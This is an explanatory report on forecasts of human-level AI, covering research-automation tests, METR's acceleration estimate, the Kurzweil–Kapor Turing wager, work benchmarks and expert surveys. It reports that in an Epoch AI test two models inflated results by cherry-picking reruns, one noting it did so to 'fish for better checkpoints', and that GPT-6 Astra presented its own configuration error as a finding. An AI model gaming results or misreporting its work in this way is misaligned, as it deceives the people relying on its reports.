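OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted tasks that agents completed without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so some of the gain may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the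 time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code that runs finished models.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but research consists of long chains of such tasks, and the agents are useful because researchers correct their mistakes. Without those corrections, an agent with a 46 per cent chance of completing each task would get through five in a row about 2 per cent of the time.

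In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of whether an agent could manage the whole research process. Two models had to invent a new way of training language models after their initial training. Their results were compared with those of a technique from a recent human paper, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but 15 per cent after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, produced no real improvement.

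Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping those that happened to score best. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on. Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in their training data, scored higher but still did not match its results, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in coming up with one.

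In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a looser task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and unrestricted web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

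The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they discarded these after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

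Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges in an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that it is known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement. Still, the scores were not close to the borderline, and Epoch AI, using a quite different test, also found that the models failed at independent research.

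These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Agents do well when they can quickly test whether they have succeeded, and badly when they have to judge for themselves whether an idea is worth another week of work. The essay predicts fast progress on the first kind of work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but does not expect this alone to produce an explosion. All the models that failed now have successors, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

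### Whether progress has sped up

A more direct test is whether AI companies are improving their models faster than before. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

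Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best public models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue from public models alone that the pace is mostly unchanged. He argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

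If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
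2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power has not sped up, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress the easy discoveries are gone, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

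A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with another of Anthropic's figures. The company estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. By Amdahl's law, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast even if that 26 per cent had taken no time. For a tenfold speedup, the other 74 per cent would also have to go more than seven times as fast, with people still in the lead. AI assistance might achieve that for writing code, but it seems unlikely for deciding what to try. The gap suggests that staff overestimate their speedup, that METR's figure is too high, or that something besides AI contributed more.

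OpenAI's success rates and the two research tests measure how much of the work machines can do, not how the pace changes as machines improve, so they do not support any particular value of r. METR's result gives only a rough indication of r. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to I^(r−1), so it stays constant if r = 1 and rises if r is greater. If what Cotra calls effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew a hundredfold between the periods METR compared, a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate gives r = 1.14, and the range from 1.1 to 2.9 gives values from 1.02 to 1.23.

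Those values are near Forethought's midpoint, but they are weak evidence because the hundredfold figure is an assumption and some of the growth came from buying chips. A one-off jump in the growth rate would also fit r = 1 with a larger c, as when a workforce adopts a good tool and then works at a new steady pace. To tell the two apart, METR would have to see whether the growth rate rises again after further progress. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent another rise over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

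### Altman and Dengel

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has declared "We are now in the singularity". Andreas Dengel, a director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), quotes and disputes this remark in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. He defines the singularity as the point where AI improves so rapidly that it in effect programs itself and people can no longer keep track, and he considers it a long-term possibility. At present, he says, people build better AI, which then helps them build the next generation, so "humans remain the innovation engine". He thinks AI still lacks continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world and causal thinking. He also notes that Altman is a businessman whose statements attract investment, and that OpenAI was planning to go public.

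In the research tests, the agents engineered well but judged ideas poorly, which supports Dengel. But his claim that the pattern "stays unchanged" is already slightly out of date. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. METR's estimate for Anthropic also implies that progress can accelerate considerably while people remain involved.

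By December 2026 Altman was speaking of being "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*, reports that he also called for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, because he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This remark implies that full RSI has not begun, which is consistent with Dengel's point that AI does not yet improve itself without people. They disagree about how long people will remain necessary. Dengel gives no date, and Altman told his interviewers that he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

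## Comparisons of machines with people on the same tasks

A forecast that machines will match people by 2029 can be checked only if someone has defined a match. Kurzweil did this in 2002, when he bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test before the end of 2029. According to the wager's page, *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

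### The wager of 2002

Turing never specified how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled the gaps. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge then exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

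- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

A computer that imitated a person perfectly could still fail. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and each named one at random as the machine, the computer would fool at least two judges 84 per cent of the time. If they also ranked the candidates at random, its chance of meeting the second condition would be only somewhat better than even. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide.

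In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer could not talk convincingly about a life it had not lived. People have bodies and senses, and their emotions shape what they can think. They learn mostly from experience and never write down most of what they learn. Kurzweil wanted his machine to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor thought this would produce at best a kind of savant, which a clever judge could expose by asking about things that aren't in books.

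In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called Kapor's points the classic arguments and declined Kapor's compliment, saying that with a "mere hundred trillion connections" he could not read all the books he wanted to. His idea of a machine that learns by reading has held up better than his hopes for brain science. Language models learn mostly from text, and people have written a great deal about what it is like to be a person.

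In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the program lacking and posted a transcript to show it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### Five minutes and two hours

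Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run better-controlled experiments. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time, so they were not just guessing.

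GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, knew little about the world and usually answered in fewer than five words. Without that persona, judges picked it as the human 36 per cent of the time. Like Eugene Goostman's, the persona lowers judges' expectations. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That is a good answer to the charge that the judges were gullible, but the typical game had only eight messages, which gave the machine few chances to make mistakes.

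The judges also asked few hard questions. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried a known trick such as telling the other party to ignore its instructions. Judges who used chatbots every day did no better than the rest.

| | Jones and Bergen (2025) | The wager |
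|---|---|---|
| Time with each candidate | Five minutes, shared between two | Two hours |
| Judges | 284 students and online workers, taking turns as judge and witness | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human rivals | One | Three |
| Condition for passing | Judges cannot reliably pick out the human | Fool two of the three judges and rank level with or above two of the three humans |

The wager's rules give a judge nearly fifty times as long with each candidate. In two hours, a judge could return to an earlier story to check its details, or teach the candidate a game and then play it. Few people would believe that a candidate was a human teenager if it gave five-word answers for that long. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and its successors might do much better, but a five-minute test cannot decide the bet, which is still open.

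Kurzweil has raised his standard for 2029. In 2005, according to AI Impacts, he treated passing the Turing test as the sign of intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In a June 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he said that human-level intelligence generally means matching the most skilled people in a given domain. He expected AI to do this in most respects by 2029, though things such as Oscar-winning screenplays might take a few more years. Keeping the date while raising the standard makes the forecast bolder. It also changes what counts as evidence, because a machine can be excellent at research without being able to pass for a person in conversation, and vice versa.

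### Mathematics

Surpassing people can mean beating an average person, a professional or everyone who has ever tried. The results of late 2026 depend heavily on which comparison a test uses.

Machines have done best on the hardest of these comparisons, open mathematical problems that no person has solved. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together and the subject of one of the million-dollar problems the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof at the time.

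With a proof checker, nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the final formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and then try to understand why it is true.

AI is also much faster than people at turning known proofs into a form that a computer can check. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun a project with the same aim in 2024, with five years of funding. Fable 5.2 was translating a proof that Andrew Wiles had found in the 1990s, so the result doesn't measure its skill at discovering proofs.

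Tests with known answers have almost stopped being useful. Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished research-level problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. To set a human baseline, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT in 2025 and gave eight teams of strong students and experts four and a half hours to work on a generally easier sample. The average team solved 19 per cent.

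A model that leads in mathematics may not lead in other fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capabilities, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits this index by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well because an automatic checker can mark millions of attempts, while no such checker exists for a business plan.

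### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 test to measure how well a system copes with something new. The player gets a series of small video games with no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score takes account of how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

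About six months later, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. MindStudio, a software company, points out that the model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart had run under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize has since verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 per cent with an adapted setup and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that it scored 79 per cent with the standard setup.

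The adapter seems fair for testing a product that keeps its reasoning in ordinary use, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. Even the lower figures are a very large rise in eight months. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a top score does not prove general intelligence. The games are short, and each has a goal the player can reach and recognise.

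### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with professional freelancers. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and web applications. The median project had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent meets this standard.

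The best agent had a rate of 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by the following summer. The agents in that round had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

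A second freelancer of equal skill would score less than 100 per cent, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work. If evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer would win about half the time. The threshold for matching a professional therefore lies somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, depending on how often evaluators judge two pieces of work equally good. Fable 5.2's score of 41 per cent does not mean that it is 41 per cent of the way to human level.

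Automated judges have been poor substitutes for the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety tuned one until it agreed with people about older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and the AI judges were poor at operating such programs.

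Good scores on work benchmarks have already misled people once. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on office tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after release, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Before each task begins, someone has already found the client, settled what the client wants and gathered the files.

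Epoch AI tried to make its test closer to a real job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results by hand against a list of everything they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

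The models' failures were mostly errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could return no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to learn from, but it put so much into a chart that readers could not have understood its point.

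*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people.

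Epoch's test probably makes AI look somewhat worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once machines can do it, machines will always fall short on the tasks that remain. The marking also reflects one organisation's taste. Still, the markers knew exactly what good work looked like, as few benchmark designers do.

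### Physical work

None of these tests involves moving physical objects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and so excludes most of the work of plumbers, nurses and cooks.

Driving is the physical task with the best comparison between machines and people. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, published an analysis of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with no one at the wheel. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than the researchers estimated for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo was studying its own cars, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimate has a wide margin of error. The result applies only to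 the cities and conditions in which the company chose to operate.

Household robots were far behind at that time. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs had to carry out 50 household chores with a simulated robot. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished chores. People steering the same simulated robots by remote control had completed thousands of examples for the programs to learn from, so the robot's body was not the limitation. The result is a year old, and a simulation leaves out many things that can go wrong in a real kitchen.

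### Reliability, judgement and learning on the job

An automation rate of 41 per cent could mean that an agent always succeeds on the same 41 per cent of projects, so clients could safely hand those over. It could also mean that the agent has a 41 per cent chance of success on every project, so someone has to check everything it produces. Udari Sehwag, who works on the Remote Labor Index at Scale AI, suggests that current agents are closer to the second case. She told HCAMag, when the best published rate was still 4.17 per cent, that agents complete parts of a project but cannot reliably finish the whole project.

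The length of a project does not seem to be enough on its own to make it hard for AI agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall on projects that had taken freelancers longer. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. But even the longest of these projects came with a complete brief. An employee on a six-month project has to notice when the brief is wrong, and the misread experiment at Epoch suggests that AI is still weak at this. So does the earlier test that Owen and Bye describe, in which models asked to invent a training method got at most 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

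Critics such as Dengel say that AI lacks causal understanding. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broad version of that claim, because winning an unexplained game requires finding out which actions cause which effects. The failed runs in Epoch's experiment support a narrower version, because GPT-6 Astra, which could work out the rules of a game, mistook the effect of its own settings for a fact about other models. A wrong theory soon leads to a visible failure in the game, but nothing in the experiment forced the model to reconsider, so its error ended up in the results.

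Continuous learning, also on Dengel's list, is harder to judge because these tests barely measure it. After training, the numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed while people use it. It can learn during a task from what it reads and from notes it keeps, but it does not turn months of practice into lasting skill as a new employee does. The Remote Labor Index stops each agent after 24 hours, so it cannot measure how much a freelancer gains from a year with the same client. Better note-keeping might partly make up for the model's lack of lasting learning. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 30 points because of the software around the model. To find out whether better note-keeping works over months, researchers would have to leave an agent in one job for that long and compare its work in the last weeks with its work in the first.

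## Surveys of AI researchers and the record of past forecasts

Tests measure how far machines have come, but forecasting a date also requires an estimate of how long the remaining progress will take. Surveys have been asking AI researchers to make such estimates for more than a decade, and some of the dates they gave have now passed.

### Every task or every job

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year was around 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Many of the replies came from participants in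 a conference on artificial general intelligence, who had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it achievable.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues reduced that problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading conferences. The first survey, in 2016, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* both went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* expanded the pool to six conferences and journals.

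Each respondent received one of two questions, chosen at random. One was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
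|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the two columns should be nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. Yet the date for jobs was later than the date for tasks by 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

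Part of the explanation may be that respondents estimated dates for a few particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, just before giving a year for all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon's work can bring to mind concrete difficulties that the words "every task" do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers a different explanation, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey instructed respondents to consider whether machines could do the jobs, not whether employers would adopt them.

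The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others gave the chance at fixed times, such as twenty years ahead. The second method consistently produced later dates.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines how analysts turn survey replies into a headline figure. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, then combines the curves into one, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents were certain that AI would arrive in 2040 and the other half were certain of 2100. The averaged curve would stay at 50 per cent for the sixty years in between, so any year in that period, such as 2070, could be called the median forecast, even though no respondent expected AI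 to arrive then.

Adamczewski prefers to give the two questions equal weight and report a range. By this method, the median expert in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance that machines could do everything by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance that they could by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. News reports usually quote only the 2047 figure, leaving out nearly all of this uncertainty and disagreement.

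### How the dates moved, and who replied

The forecast date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Then, between two nearly identical AI Impacts surveys run fourteen months apart, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for jobs 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. Both were impressive, but the forecast for jobs cannot have had a strong basis if a year's news could move it by 48 years.

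Before that, forecast dates had not been getting steadily closer. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 participants. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small enough that this could be due to chance, and Zhang's team had also changed the definition.

Only about one in seven of the researchers invited in 2023 replied. If half of those who replied hold some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 7 to 93 per cent. The true share is surely far from either extreme, but people do not decline at random. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions.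 He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and in some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. If sceptics like Dietterich tend to decline, the surveys overstate how strongly the field expects such machines.

Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in about 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in about 74. That difference is three times as large as the shift in the overall forecast for this milestone since then.

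### "More than 25 years"

Oren Etzioni, who then ran an AI institute founded by Paul Allen, thought the Müller and Bostrom poll had given the public a false impression. In 2016 he had the AAAI send its 193 fellows one question, asking when people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied, or 41 per cent. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the experts placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

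Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied that people can foresee something more than 25 years away and worry about it now. Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. His "more than 25 years" category also grouped fellows who expected it in 2045 with those who expected it in 2500. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence within about thirty years of a machine that could do most professions, so most of them would have chosen "more than 25 years" too. The two polls differ mainly in how the researchers described the results.

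An AAAI panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and published the results in March 2025. Of those who answered its best-known question, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Either side could cite the progress since then as support, depending on what "current approaches" covers. The leading models of 2026 are still large trained networks, but developers have added far more training by trial and error, along with tools and teams of agents.

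### Expert panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that answers new questions every few months, many of them about events only a few years away, to make it possible to learn who forecasts well, which a one-off survey about 2047 does not allow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time, and gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Nearly all the forecasts implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting when they spoke of imminent superintelligence.

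In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematics problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median forecast for such a result was about 2054. If the solution stands, that forecast was about 28 years too late.

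That would be a large miss, but it would not justify subtracting 28 years from all the researchers' other dates, since mathematics suits AI training unusually well. The 2016 survey is a fairer sample because several of its nearer forecasts are now due. Respondents expected AI to translate as well as an amateur by 2024, which was about right. They expected it to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing so three years earlier. They expected it to drive trucks by 2027, but driverless trucks still run on only a few routes.

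Experts have been more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of a milder possibility, that in the next few years AI will advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20 per cent. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of forecasting on many subjects, put it at 8 per cent. Estimates reached 18 per cent assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The forecasters were judging a threefold speed-up, which METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic does not yet reach.

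Opinion also depends on where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models months before anyone else, but they have also chosen to work at companies whose value depends on rapid progress, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from better information.

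Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result does not show when they expect superintelligence, since someone could hold that view whether they expect it in 2028 or 2060.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". This is almost exactly the milestone in AI Impacts' question about occupations, and machines had not reached it by 1985. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem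 prediction took until the 2020s.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Simon's forecasts with others by I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. It includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so nobody can use it to work out how often AI forecasters are wrong.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala attempted a more systematic study. They took 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI, the earliest from 1950, from a collection assembled by the Singularity Institute. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

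Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates, which would suggest that expertise is no help in making these forecasts. Grace later traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Both men accepted the correction.

The clustering of forecasts at 15 to 25 years ahead is a problem for the surveys, because researchers in 2023 gave a date of 2047, which was 24 years away. If people simply choose a date that feels comfortably far away, the predicted date will move one year later every year. This criticism does not fit Kurzweil, who chose 2029 when it was thirty years away and still gives that date now that it is three years away.

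### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained many forecasts for 2009. In 2010 he assessed 147 of them himself and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong, so he could claim a success rate of 86 per cent.

Armstrong then recruited volunteers to grade forecasts for 2009 from the same book. They judged fewer than half of them true or mostly true. In 2020 another group graded the book's forecasts for 2019 and found about a quarter true or mostly true and more than half simply false.

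One forecast shows how such different totals can come from the same text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech, for many pairs of languages. An iPhone app that translated speech between English and Spanish did go on sale that year. A generous marker could count the forecast as correct because Kurzweil had foreseen the technology a decade ahead and it had arrived on time, while a strict one could count it as wrong because hardly anybody had such an app and it covered only one pair of languages. Both marks are defensible because Kurzweil didn't specify how many people "commonly" meant. If he had written that a tenth of international calls would use automatic translation, both markers would have had to agree that he was wrong. Phones now translate conversations routinely, so the technology did develop in the direction he expected, but later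 than he forecast.

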